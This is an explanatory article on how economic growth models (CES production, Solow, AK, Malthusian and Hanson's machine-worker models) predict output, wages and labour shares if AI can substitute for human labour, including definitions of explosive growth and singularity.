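# Economic Growth Models of Transformative AI: Malthusian, Solow and Singularity Outcomes

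## Growth rates, production functions and what counts as explosive growth

Economic growth models are small sets of equations that describe how an economy's output changes over decades as people save, build machines, have children and invent things. Economists built the standard models to explain industrial-era growth. Since the early 2000s, some have used the same equations to ask what would happen to output and wages if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most or all of the work that people do.

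Average income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will change it. A commentary on that essay, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), takes a more sober view, suggesting that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent, and that AI might simply be the next one.

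Growth is steady only when averaged over long periods. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) reports that output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace in 1995–2004. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that the trend is also less regular in England and Western Europe.

Growth models allow four broad outcomes. In a Malthusian outcome, the number of workers, human or digital, grows while a resource such as land stays fixed, until pay or income per worker is near subsistence or running cost. In a Solow outcome, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so accumulating machines brings a one-off gain, and lasting growth in income per person has to come from technology. In an AK outcome, output is proportional to capital, so accumulation alone keeps the economy growing, possibly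 much faster than now. In a singularity outcome, the growth rate rises with output so quickly that the equation gives infinite output at a finite date.

### Production functions and income shares

A production function is a formula that gives output from capital, labour and technology. Capital means durable things that people make for use in production, such as machines, buildings and computers, and labour means human work. The simplest form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour.

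Economists usually add two assumptions. The first is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this assumption by imagining a second earth with the same labour and capital, which would presumably produce as much as the first. The second assumption is competition, which leads firms to bid for workers until the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and to bid for machines in the same way. Under both assumptions, wages and the returns to capital add up exactly to total output.

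The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. In rich countries the capital share has been about one third. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If output rose tenfold while the labour share dropped from two thirds to one third, workers together would earn five times as much.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Economists estimate its growth by subtraction. Suppose capital grows by 3 per cent in a year and hours worked by 1.5 per cent. If capital's share of income is one third and labour's is two thirds, each contributes one percentage point of growth. If output grew by 3 per cent, the remaining point is TFP growth. It includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as any errors in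 measuring output, capital or labour.

### The elasticity of substitution

Most of the disagreement about AI and growth is over the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by ε per cent.

Economists call inputs gross complements if their elasticity of substitution is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. When an input becomes more abundant, its share of total income falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys more left shoes because they are cheap. Food and other goods have an elasticity below one. When food was scarcer, its price was so high that people spent a larger part of their income on it. Factory-made and handmade goods have an elasticity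 above one, and people spent a larger part of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful.

The usual formula holds ε constant, hence its name, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and more technical version of the survey, write it as

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

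Here a is the weight on capital, and A and B are technology terms. A rise in A lets each machine do the work of more machines, and a rise in B lets each worker do the work of more workers. ρ is ε on a more convenient scale. It is negative when ε is below one, positive when ε is above one, and equal to one when the two inputs are perfect substitutes. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), in which capital always earns the share a of income.

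Suppose a bakery's capital is its ovens and its labour is its bakers. Technology is fixed, a is one third, and units are chosen so that the bakery starts with one unit of ovens and one of bakers and produces one unit of bread. The number of ovens then increases 100-fold while the number of bakers stays the same.

| Elasticity ε | ρ | Bread, as a multiple of the start | Bakers' share of income | Pay per baker, as a multiple of the start |
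|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 4.6 | 67% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 17% | 4.0 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 34 | 2% | 1.0 |

With an elasticity of one half, ovens stand idle for want of bakers. Output can never pass 1.5 times its starting level, even with a billion ovens, and nearly all the income goes to the bakers. With an elasticity of two there is no ceiling. The bakers' share collapses, yet their pay quadruples, because plentiful ovens still make each baker somewhat more useful. Only when an oven can do everything a baker does, kneading and serving included, do extra ovens leave pay where it was. (All this assumes that the bakery needs nothing else in fixed supply.)

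Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing that ε is at or below one for the economy as a whole. They define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In many of the models Davidson reviewed, the decisive condition for much faster growth is likewise that ε rises above one. This condition is weaker than perfect substitution, since it requires only that some quantity of machines, possibly a very large one, can replace any worker.

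### The Kaldor facts

In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor observed that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run and that the labour share of income stays roughly constant. Growth theorists have treated both regularities as benchmarks ever since.

The second fact is odd if ε is below one. Capital per worker has risen enormously since the nineteenth century, so by the logic of the bakery, labour's share should have risen towards 100 per cent. The usual explanation is that technology has mostly raised B, the productivity of workers, at around 2 per cent a year. Effective labour, BL, then grows as fast as the capital stock, which keeps the shares constant, and income per person grows at the same 2 per cent as B. Trammell and Korinek argue that AI good enough to replace labour in production would break both regularities, raising growth dramatically and pushing the labour share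 towards zero.

Neither fact is a law of nature. World growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, so a constant rate is itself fairly recent.

### Four growth paths

Claims that AI will "accelerate growth" can refer to different curves. The simplest is exponential growth, which is growth at any constant percentage rate. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent a year and in about 2.6 years at 30 per cent. An economy that moved from the first rate to the second and stayed there would have changed dramatically, but its growth would again be exponential.

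Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising. In the mildest case considered here, double-exponential growth, the rate rises by a constant percentage each year. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, get this result in an AK economy where technology also improves steadily, because each unit of capital then produces more new capital every year. If growth starts at 2 per cent and the rate rises by 2 per cent of itself annually, to 2.04 per cent, then 2.08, it reaches 30 per cent after about 135 years. Output is then about 1.2 million times its starting level, compared with about 15 times if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

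Hyperbolic growth is more extreme because the growth rate itself rises with output. Suppose the rate is proportional to output raised to a power e (a parameter, not the base of natural logarithms). With e = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. Starting from 2 per cent, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

Tracking 1/Y^e shows the same result for any positive e. If Y grows at the rate kY^e, then 1/Y^e falls by e × k each year and reaches zero on a definite date, when Y would have to be infinite. That date is 1/(e × initial growth rate) years from the start. With an initial growth rate of 2 per cent, it is 100 years away for e = 0.5, 50 years for e = 1 and 25 years for e = 2. Aghion and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for the level of technology.

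| Path | Output after 25 years | After 45 years | After 49 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Constant 30% | 710 | 134,000 | 383,000 |
| Rate starts at 2% and rises 2% a year | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Rate starts at 2% and is proportional to output (e = 1) | 2 | 10 | 50 |

*Output as a multiple of its starting level.*

The hyperbolic path looks unremarkable for a generation. Over the half-century, it stays below the path of steady 30 per cent growth until less than an hour before the blow-up date. We can therefore infer rather little about people's incomes in any particular year before that date from whether an equation contains an infinity.

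Modellers can also introduce an infinity unintentionally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the common equation in which a quantity A increases at a speed proportional to A^r. Growth is exponential when r is exactly one and hyperbolic when r is even slightly above one, so anyone who uses this equation to model faster-than-exponential growth also gets an infinity at a finite date. Double-exponential growth, which lies between the two, needs a different form, such as a speed proportional to A × log A. Ord thinks this could arise if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number.

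### What the infinity means

Trammell and Korinek observe that basic physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth that never ends. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects output to become infinite. He reads the blow-up date as a time before which something outside the model must take over. An exponential curve can likewise describe the early part of a process very well even though the process later levels off.

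This seems a fair answer to the complaint that a model with an infinity in it must be worthless. It leaves open how far the equation can be trusted, which might be up to ten times today's output or a million times. On the hyperbolic path with e = 1, growth reaches 30 per cent after about 47 years, when output is only 15 times its starting level. A sceptic about very fast growth therefore has to explain why the equation would fail before output reaches that level, which is much harder than objecting to the infinity.

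### Definitions of explosive growth and singularity

The usual threshold for explosive growth, taken from Davidson, is an increase of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) explains that world output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, so the threshold is ten times the normal pace. The 3 per cent is higher than the 2 per cent for income per person in leading economies because it includes population growth and poorer countries catching up. China's economy grew by about 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018, one of the fastest sustained expansions of any large economy.

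*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring gross world product to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it then recovered to 95, the 36 per cent growth would not count. A single year above the threshold is enough, however, so a burst of automation that raised output once and then stopped could qualify.

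Other economists use "explosive" to describe the shape of the curve. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply it to any super-exponential growth. Steady growth of 30 per cent meets Davidson's 2021 definition but is not super-exponential. The double-exponential path that starts at 2 per cent meets the 2026 definition immediately but takes more than a century to meet the 2021 one.

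The term "singularity" is used even more loosely. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) uses it for a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply, without requiring anything to become infinite. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, where the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. They class the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, as Type I and those of the writer Vernor Vinge as Type II. Trammell and Korinek's earlier survey generally avoids the word because of this ambiguity. In the strict sense, a singularity is the Type II case, the finite date at which a hyperbolic equation gives infinite output. This definition has the advantage that anyone can check it mathematically.

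## Solow and AK models when machines can replace workers

### The Solow steady state

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow asked how much capital an economy would accumulate if people always saved the same share of their income. The model in Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* is still where most courses on growth begin. Let s be the share of output that people save and invest, δ the share of capital that wears out each year, and n the growth rate of the workforce. If each worker has capital k and produces f(k), capital per worker changes each year by

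sf(k) − (δ + n)k.

Investment adds sf(k). The economy needs (δ + n)k just to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers. (Solow measured output after subtracting wear, so his own equation has no δ.)

Suppose people save 20 per cent of their income, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and the workforce is constant. Production is Cobb–Douglas with a capital share of one third, so output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker. With 1 unit of capital per worker, output is 1, investment is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so capital accumulates. With 27 units, output is 3, investment is 0.6 and wear is 1.35, so capital shrinks. With 8 units, output is 2, and investment and wear are both 0.4, so capital stays constant. This is the steady state, and the economy ends up there wherever it starts, unless it has no capital at all.

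Growth stops because of diminishing returns. Eight times as many machines per worker produce only twice as much, but eight times as many wear out and need replacing. Saving more raises growth only for a while. If people saved 40 per cent instead of 20, output would eventually be 41 per cent higher, and growth would stop again. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) stated the general result that a higher saving rate permanently raises the level of output, but the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technology.

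When capital and labour are gross complements, effective labour, BL, sets a ceiling on output that more saving cannot raise. Better machines cannot raise it either, so income per worker can keep growing only if B keeps rising.

### AI as a one-off gain

AI fits easily into this model if it makes the economy more productive but leaves workers as necessary as before. Suppose AI raises TFP once, by 10 per cent. In the example, output immediately rises from 2 to 2.2. Investment rises from 0.40 to 0.44 while wear is still 0.40, so the economy starts accumulating capital again. Capital stops growing at about 9.2 units, with output at 2.31, 15 per cent above the old level.

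The extra 5 per cent comes from machines that people could afford because AI had made them richer. Aghion and colleagues show that when TFP grows steadily, output per worker grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast, where α is the capital share. If α is one third, the multiplier is 1.5, so a 10 per cent rise in TFP raises output per worker by about 15 per cent (1.1^1.5 ≈ 1.15).

This second part of the gain comes slowly. It adds only about 0.17 percentage points to annual growth at first, and half of it is still to come after 20 years. Growth then returns to its old rate. Pay also ends up 15 per cent higher, since the labour share is constant in the Cobb–Douglas case. AI would have to keep delivering such improvements to raise growth permanently in this model.

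### Machines that replace workers completely

Solow noticed in 1956 that the steady state was not inevitable. He drew one economy so productive and so thrifty that capital per worker grew without limit. Machines that can do everything a worker does make this possible. In that case

Y = AK + BL,

where A is what one unit of capital produces in a year and B is what one worker produces. Since the economy can turn output into new machines one for one, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

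The capital stock grows each year by s(AK + BL) − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

sA − δ + sBL/K.

The last term, the workers' contribution, shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate, leaving growth of sA − δ. Output is then almost proportional to capital, which makes this an AK model. Returns to capital don't diminish, because each new machine also adds labour.

The growth rate still depends on A. In the table, the saving rate stays at 20 per cent and depreciation at 5 per cent a year, so a machine lasts 20 years on average.

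| A | Time for a machine to produce its own value | New machines financed over its lifetime | Long-run growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.8 | None | — |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 1.6 | 3% | 23 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 4 | 15% | 5 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 | 35% | 2.3 years |

If A is 0.2, growth stops even though machines can do every job. People consume four fifths of what each machine makes, and the rest is not enough to replace the machine when it wears out. Output settles at five times what the workers could produce alone. If A is 0.4, growth is 3 per cent, unremarkable by historical standards. It reaches the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth only if A is at least 1.75.

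Removing the labour bottleneck makes the growth rate depend on how quickly machines can be used to make more machines, which may still be slow. Anyone who expects fast growth because AI will soon be able to do all jobs therefore also needs to show that the machines produce enough relative to what they cost to build and run.

Saving also matters for growth again. The standard growth model before Solow, developed by the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, implied that a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow recalled in his lecture that he had found this implausible. When machines can replace workers, an economy always has surplus labour because it can build more machines, and doubling the saving rate more than doubles growth. At A = 1, growth rises from 15 to 35 per cent.

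If A keeps rising, the growth rate rises too. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. When A rises by a constant percentage each year, sA does too, and output follows the double-exponential path. Starting from A = 0.4, an improvement of 2 per cent a year takes growth from 3 to 30 per cent in about 75 years. At 10 per cent a year, the same increase takes between 15 and 16 years.

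They also give a reason to expect A to rise. While workers are the bottleneck, the most profitable inventions tend to be those that make workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, capital becomes plentiful and a shortage of workers no longer limits what it can produce, so improving the machines brings the best return.

### Imperfect substitutes and complements

The growth result holds even if machines and workers are imperfect substitutes, as long as the elasticity of substitution ε stays above one (gross substitutes). As machines accumulate, output per machine falls toward a floor, which equals A when the weights in the CES formula are folded into A and B. Long-run growth is therefore again sA − δ.

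The following table assumes that the workforce and its technology B are constant, that the capital share is one third in the Cobb–Douglas case, and that sA is greater than δ.

| Elasticity ε | Growth with A fixed | Growth with A rising steadily | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below one | Stops | Stops | Reaches a ceiling | Rises towards 100% |
| One (Cobb–Douglas) | Stops | Half the growth rate of A | Rises with output | Constant |
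| Above one but finite | sA − δ | Keeps accelerating | Rises at 1/ε of output's growth rate | Falls towards zero |
| Infinite | sA − δ | Keeps accelerating | Constant | Falls towards zero |

In the long run, more capable machines mostly enrich workers whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5 or 0.9, because labour is the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that AI which makes capital more productive would not transform the economy unless it also changed the elasticity.

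If workers' technology B is already rising, as it has been at around 2 per cent a year, the economy grows either at the growth rate of B or at the rate at which machines can multiply, sA − δ. It grows at the slower of these rates if workers and machines are gross complements, and at the faster if they are gross substitutes. If A were 1, moving from complements to substitutes would raise growth from 2 to 15 per cent. If machines could multiply by only 1 per cent a year, the same move would raise growth only from 1 per cent, where the shortage of machines limits it, to 2 per cent, the growth rate of workers' technology.

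### How saving responds

The calculations so far assume a saving rate of 20 per cent, but a machine with A = 0.4 yields 35 per cent a year after wear, and people might save much more for that return. In the standard theory of saving, consumption grows at (r − θ)/η, where r is the return, θ is how impatient people are and η is how strongly they prefer to consume the same amount every year. With the conventional-looking values θ = 2 per cent and η = 2, consumption would grow by 16.5 per cent a year instead of 3, which would require people to save 54 per cent of their income. Even the economy with A = 0.2, which stagnated in the table, would grow by 6.5 per cent a year.

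Few households plan this carefully. In his lecture, Solow called the immortal, perfectly far-sighted consumer of such models "far-fetched", though he was curious where the assumption would lead. The calculation is still a useful warning that a fixed saving rate may understate growth once returns are very high.

People might respond to the higher return by saving less for a time, since they can reach any given level of future wealth with smaller savings. But Trammell and Korinek show that lower saving cannot hold growth down forever if A keeps rising and η has an upper limit. The return r rises with A, and consumption growth has to rise with it. To keep growth down, people would need to become ever more unwilling to postpone consumption as they got richer.

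Who receives the income also matters. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described an economy in which automation eventually makes everyone poorer, and Trammell and Korinek give a simplified version. The young work and save half their wages. The old spend all the income from their investments and the capital itself. Better robots raise output for one period but lower wages, so the young save less and the next generation has less capital. Doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 29 per cent, and output ends up below its original level.

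This result arises without the usual kind of market failure, but it depends on wage earners doing all the saving. Trammell and Korinek cite research by Andrew Berg and colleagues which found that people who live mainly from capital save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly from wages. In that case, a shift of income towards capital should increase investment and speed up growth. A government could undo the Sachs–Kotlikoff effect by subsidising investment or transferring money from the old to the young.

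### Machines that make machines

The model Y = AK + BL treats consumer goods and machines as one product. But AI might automate robot factories long before nursing homes, or the reverse, and the order matters a great deal.

Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray studied an economy in which robots could replace workers in making final goods, but were worse at making more robots. Trammell and Korinek describe two possible outcomes. If, with plenty of capital available, adding one robot to the robot factory yields more than one extra robot, the robot population can sustain itself. The economy then grows as in an AK model, and the human share of income falls to zero. If it yields less than one, people still have to make the robots. Output rises to a higher level and then stops growing, and the workers' share of income approaches 100 per cent, even though robots can do every job outside the robot factory.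 Mookherjee and Ray named the dividing line the von Neumann singularity condition, after John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. Despite the name, growth beyond it is only exponential.

Now suppose that machines can make machines without human labour, but consumer goods still need workers. If A = 1 and a fifth of all capital is used to make more capital, the capital stock grows by 15 per cent a year. If consumer goods have a Cobb–Douglas production function with a capital share of one third, consumption grows at a third of that rate, or 5 per cent. Wages also grow by 5 per cent, and workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods.

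This would combine rapid growth with a stable labour share, which seems attractive, but it requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. If the elasticity is higher, the labour share eventually collapses. If it is lower, consumption soon grows no faster than workers' technology, however many machines are produced. Trammell and Korinek regard the case as technically possible but set it aside because it requires this exact value. Still, it shows that machine production can boom without a comparable boom in living standards.

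### Robots that never improve

Full automation can become profitable even if AI doesn't get cheaper. Suppose someone could already build a machine capable of any work, but only at a very high price. Nobody would buy it while wages were low. But as ordinary technology improved, wages would rise relative to the machine's price.

Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. With a capital share of one third, robots become worth building once the capital stock per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that replaces one worker. Suppose capital per worker is $250,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year. A robot costing $2 million would become profitable after 70 years. One costing $20 million would take about 186 years, so a tenfold difference in price delays automation by only about 116 years.

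From then on, labour no longer limits growth. Growth accelerates as TFP improves, and the labour share declines towards zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this regime will probably arrive at some point even if current AI disappoints, provided machines can do all work at some finite price and wages keep rising. They trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back at least to the historian John Habakkuk, who in 1962 compared nineteenth-century American and British technology.

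The argument gives strong support for the direction of change but little guidance on its timing. It would also fail if there were essential work that no machine could do at any price, which is the central case in task models.

### When pay rises, stagnates or falls

As in the bakery, pay can rise while the labour share falls. If output grows by 15 per cent a year and the elasticity is 2, pay grows by 7.5 per cent a year and doubles in less than ten years. If the elasticity is 10, pay grows by 1.5 per cent a year. Under perfect substitution, pay rises only as fast as B.

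Extra machines do not reduce the average wage in any of these cases. Trammell and Korinek prove that this holds whenever output depends only on capital and labour, with constant returns to scale and no increasing returns to capital. They compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills are different, existing workers gain as a group, although those in the most exposed occupations may lose.

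Wages can fall until the economy has built enough equipment. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI capital from ordinary capital. In its model, when AI is a near-perfect substitute for workers, expanding it lowers their wages. With ordinary capital fixed and earning a third of income, doubling the combined number of human and artificial workers would cut wages by about 21 per cent.

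Wages can also fall permanently, because robots and human workers compete for capital. Trammell and Korinek show this in a model with two ways to produce output. Robots can work alone, with each unit of capital producing A units of output, or people can work with equipment under a standard Cobb–Douglas production function. Owners put their capital wherever it earns more.

Take the Solow economy from earlier, with 8 units of capital per worker, output of 2 and pay of 1.33. An extra unit of equipment there adds only 0.083 to output. If robots with A = 0.4 become available, it makes sense to convert equipment into robots until the remaining equipment is scarce enough to earn 0.4 as well. Only 0.76 units per worker are left. Output jumps to 3.8, but pay drops to 0.61, a fall of 54 per cent. (In a real economy the change would take years, as firms stopped replacing old equipment.)

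| | Before robots | After robots (A = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per worker | 8 | 0.76 |
| Robots per worker, in units of capital | 0 | 7.24 |
| Output per worker | 2 | 3.8 |
| Pay | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| Labour share | 67% | 16% |

Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting. This is consistent with their result about extra machines, because the cause here is better robots, not more capital. Once robots are in use, accumulating more of them leaves pay unchanged, but each further improvement draws more equipment away from workers. With a capital share of one third, pay rises only if workers' technology, B, improves more than half as fast as the robots. If robots became 10 per cent more productive each year, B would have to grow by more than 5 per cent a year, well above its historical rate.

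In the same example, workers could suffer the distributional effects of an AK economy without getting its sustained growth. Firms would certainly adopt robots with A = 0.2, because they are more than twice as productive as the last unit of equipment. But at a saving rate of 20 per cent, output would slightly more than double and then stop growing, with pay 35 per cent below its starting level.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more comforting conclusion about wages. He assumes that a finite amount of computation can eventually do any kind of work, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. All the work that growth depends on is eventually automated, and output becomes a sum of what computers and people contribute, much like AK + BL. A worker can earn no more than the cost of the computation that would do the same job. If the computation to replace an accountant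 costs $50,000 a year, no firm will pay an accountant more. Some inessential work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, may remain entirely human, but only because people do it for less than the computation would cost.

The labour share falls to zero in this economy too. But Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, they could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and be better off.

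Restrepo's conclusion differs from that of the robot example because he compares the AI economy with an earlier one that used no computation, so people in the zone need nothing from outside. In the robot example they need equipment, and its owners can now earn 40 per cent a year from robots. Workers would have to pay that much to rent the equipment, which reduces their wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, and land in fixed supply is one such resource. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, add that today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could gain from the whole move from no automation to full automation and still lose from the part that remains.

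The total also doesn't show what happens to particular people. Restrepo finds that pay adjusts gradually if computing power is the scarce input, since firms automate each job only when they have the computing power to spare. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, pay can drop suddenly, because the last workers doing an essential task earn a large scarcity premium and lose it when an algorithm can do the task.

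### How far the deductions reach

Solow began his 1956 paper by warning that if a theory's results depend sensitively on a "crucial" assumption, and that assumption is dubious, the results are dubious too. He was criticising the Harrod–Domar assumption that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. The AK model's crucial assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers stays above one however many machines there are. But machines might replace the next million workers easily and the last million hardly at all. Growth would then accelerate until it hit a bottleneck that the equation leaves out.

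Thompson and colleagues doubt that constant returns would persist after the transition. Rare minerals could limit growth even if computation and labour were unlimited. As incomes rise, people also spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. In sport, they argue, human struggle is part of what the audience is paying for, so no amount of computation can replace it.

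They also question Restrepo's assumption that computing power keeps growing. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, although chips for parallel computing, which AI uses, have kept improving for longer. By contrast, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. In AK terms, part of that growth comes from a rising A, which can continue indefinitely, and part from spending a larger share of income on chips, which cannot.

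Deduction is most useful for ruling things out. If machines replace workers at a reasonable cost and can build more of themselves, and nothing else is scarce, the labour share will not stay near two thirds, except in special cases such as Cobb–Douglas consumer goods. Nor does full automation alone imply 30 per cent growth. But the algebra is equally valid for an A of 0.2 and an A of 2, and it does not show which is closer to the truth or when the elasticity might rise above one. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) derive a growth explosion from an extended Solow model but still consider one very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

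## Malthusian models with fixed land or resources

An AK economy can keep growing because it can make more of everything it uses. But no economy can make much more land, sunlight or metal ore. In a model with such an input, growth in the number of workers can use up the gains from better technology. The English economist Thomas Malthus made this argument about human populations in 1798.

### Malthus's model

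Suppose a country has a fixed amount of farmland. Each extra farmer adds less food than the last, so income per person falls as the population grows. People who eat well have more children and live longer, so the population grows until income has fallen to subsistence, the level at which births equal deaths. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* compares this process to a herd of antelopes multiplying until it fills the plain.

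*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the equations that most empirical work uses. With simpler letters they are:

- Wage: w = t − hp
- Birth rate: b = b₀ + b₁w
- Death rate: d = d₀ − d₁w

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage and p is the logarithm of the population. Better technology or more land raises t, and h measures how strongly crowding lowers the wage. The population stops growing when births equal deaths, which happens at a wage of

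w* = (d₀ − b₀)/(b₁ + d₁).

The long-run wage doesn't depend on t, so neither better technology nor more land affects it. A permanently higher death rate, however, makes the survivors richer.

Suppose labour and land each earn half of all income, and a new plough doubles what a given number of farmers can grow. Income per person doubles at first. The population then grows until it is four times as large, and income per person is back where it started. Total output and land rents are also four times as large. This adjustment can be slow. If an income 10 per cent above subsistence raises population growth by 0.2 percentage points, half of the gain in income per person remains after about 70 years.

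Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared pre-industrial societies and found this pattern. Better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but not with significantly higher incomes. (Michael Kremer's version of the model adds that more people also have more ideas.)

The Malthusian pattern ended when technology began to improve faster than the population grew. According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the Industrial Revolution made labour, which had been plentiful, the scarce input, and average pay rose to about 20 times subsistence.

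### Hanson's model of machine workers

Higher pay does not lead people in rich countries to have many more children, but it might well lead investors to build more machines. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it would work if we could copy minds like software.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, announced such a model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The full version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, has the production function

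Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour can be human or machine. The exponents, which are those of Hanson's main example, add up to 0.77. Doubling all three inputs therefore raises output by only 71 per cent, as if something else, such as land, were in fixed supply.

Hanson assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology grows by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. As long as machine workers are too expensive to build, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and wages rise along with output per person.

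That changes once a machine worker can earn enough to cover the cost of owning it. Suppose a computer that can do a translator's job costs $100,000 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Its owner gives up $5,000 a year in interest, and the computer loses value at a rate of about $35,000 a year because newer ones are cheaper, so it has to earn about $40,000 a year. If translators earn more than that, investors will build more machine translators until the extra profit is gone. Two years later the computer costs $50,000 and the wage is $20,000. After ten years the wage is $1,250, and human translators have to accept the same.

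Output grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. Over ten years it rises about 90-fold, while the number of workers rises about 2,900-fold and pay falls by 97 per cent. Subsistence here is the cost of running a computer, which keeps falling, whereas the subsistence level of Malthus's farmers was fixed.

Hanson calls these estimates conservative, because technology in the model improves no faster when the economy grows faster. In a variant where people learn by producing, cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without end. But he also assumes that machines never wear out, that factories produce them instantly, and that computer prices keep halving forever, all of which make growth too fast. The 45 per cent figure is better evidence of how much faster growth could be than of any particular rate.

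The result for wages is also less robust than it looks. If rich people want some services that only humans can provide, and the exponent on purely human labour falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages then rise by about 30 per cent a year instead of collapsing, because people receive a constant share of a rapidly growing total. It is hard to know whether spending on human performers, nurses or priests would keep up with an economy growing that fast.

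### Who gains from cheap copies

Hanson's later work is about machine workers called brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of specific people's brains. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and a firm makes 10,000 copies, training adds $100 to the cost of each copy.

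In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that such a wage might buy a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power and a network connection.

Total wealth would still grow rapidly. Landowners, and the owners of businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, would get richer about as fast as the economy grew. Hanson expects humans to live much as retirees do today, on assets instead of wages. Their share of all wealth would fall, but the total value of their assets would rise quickly. He advises people to diversify their assets away from wages.

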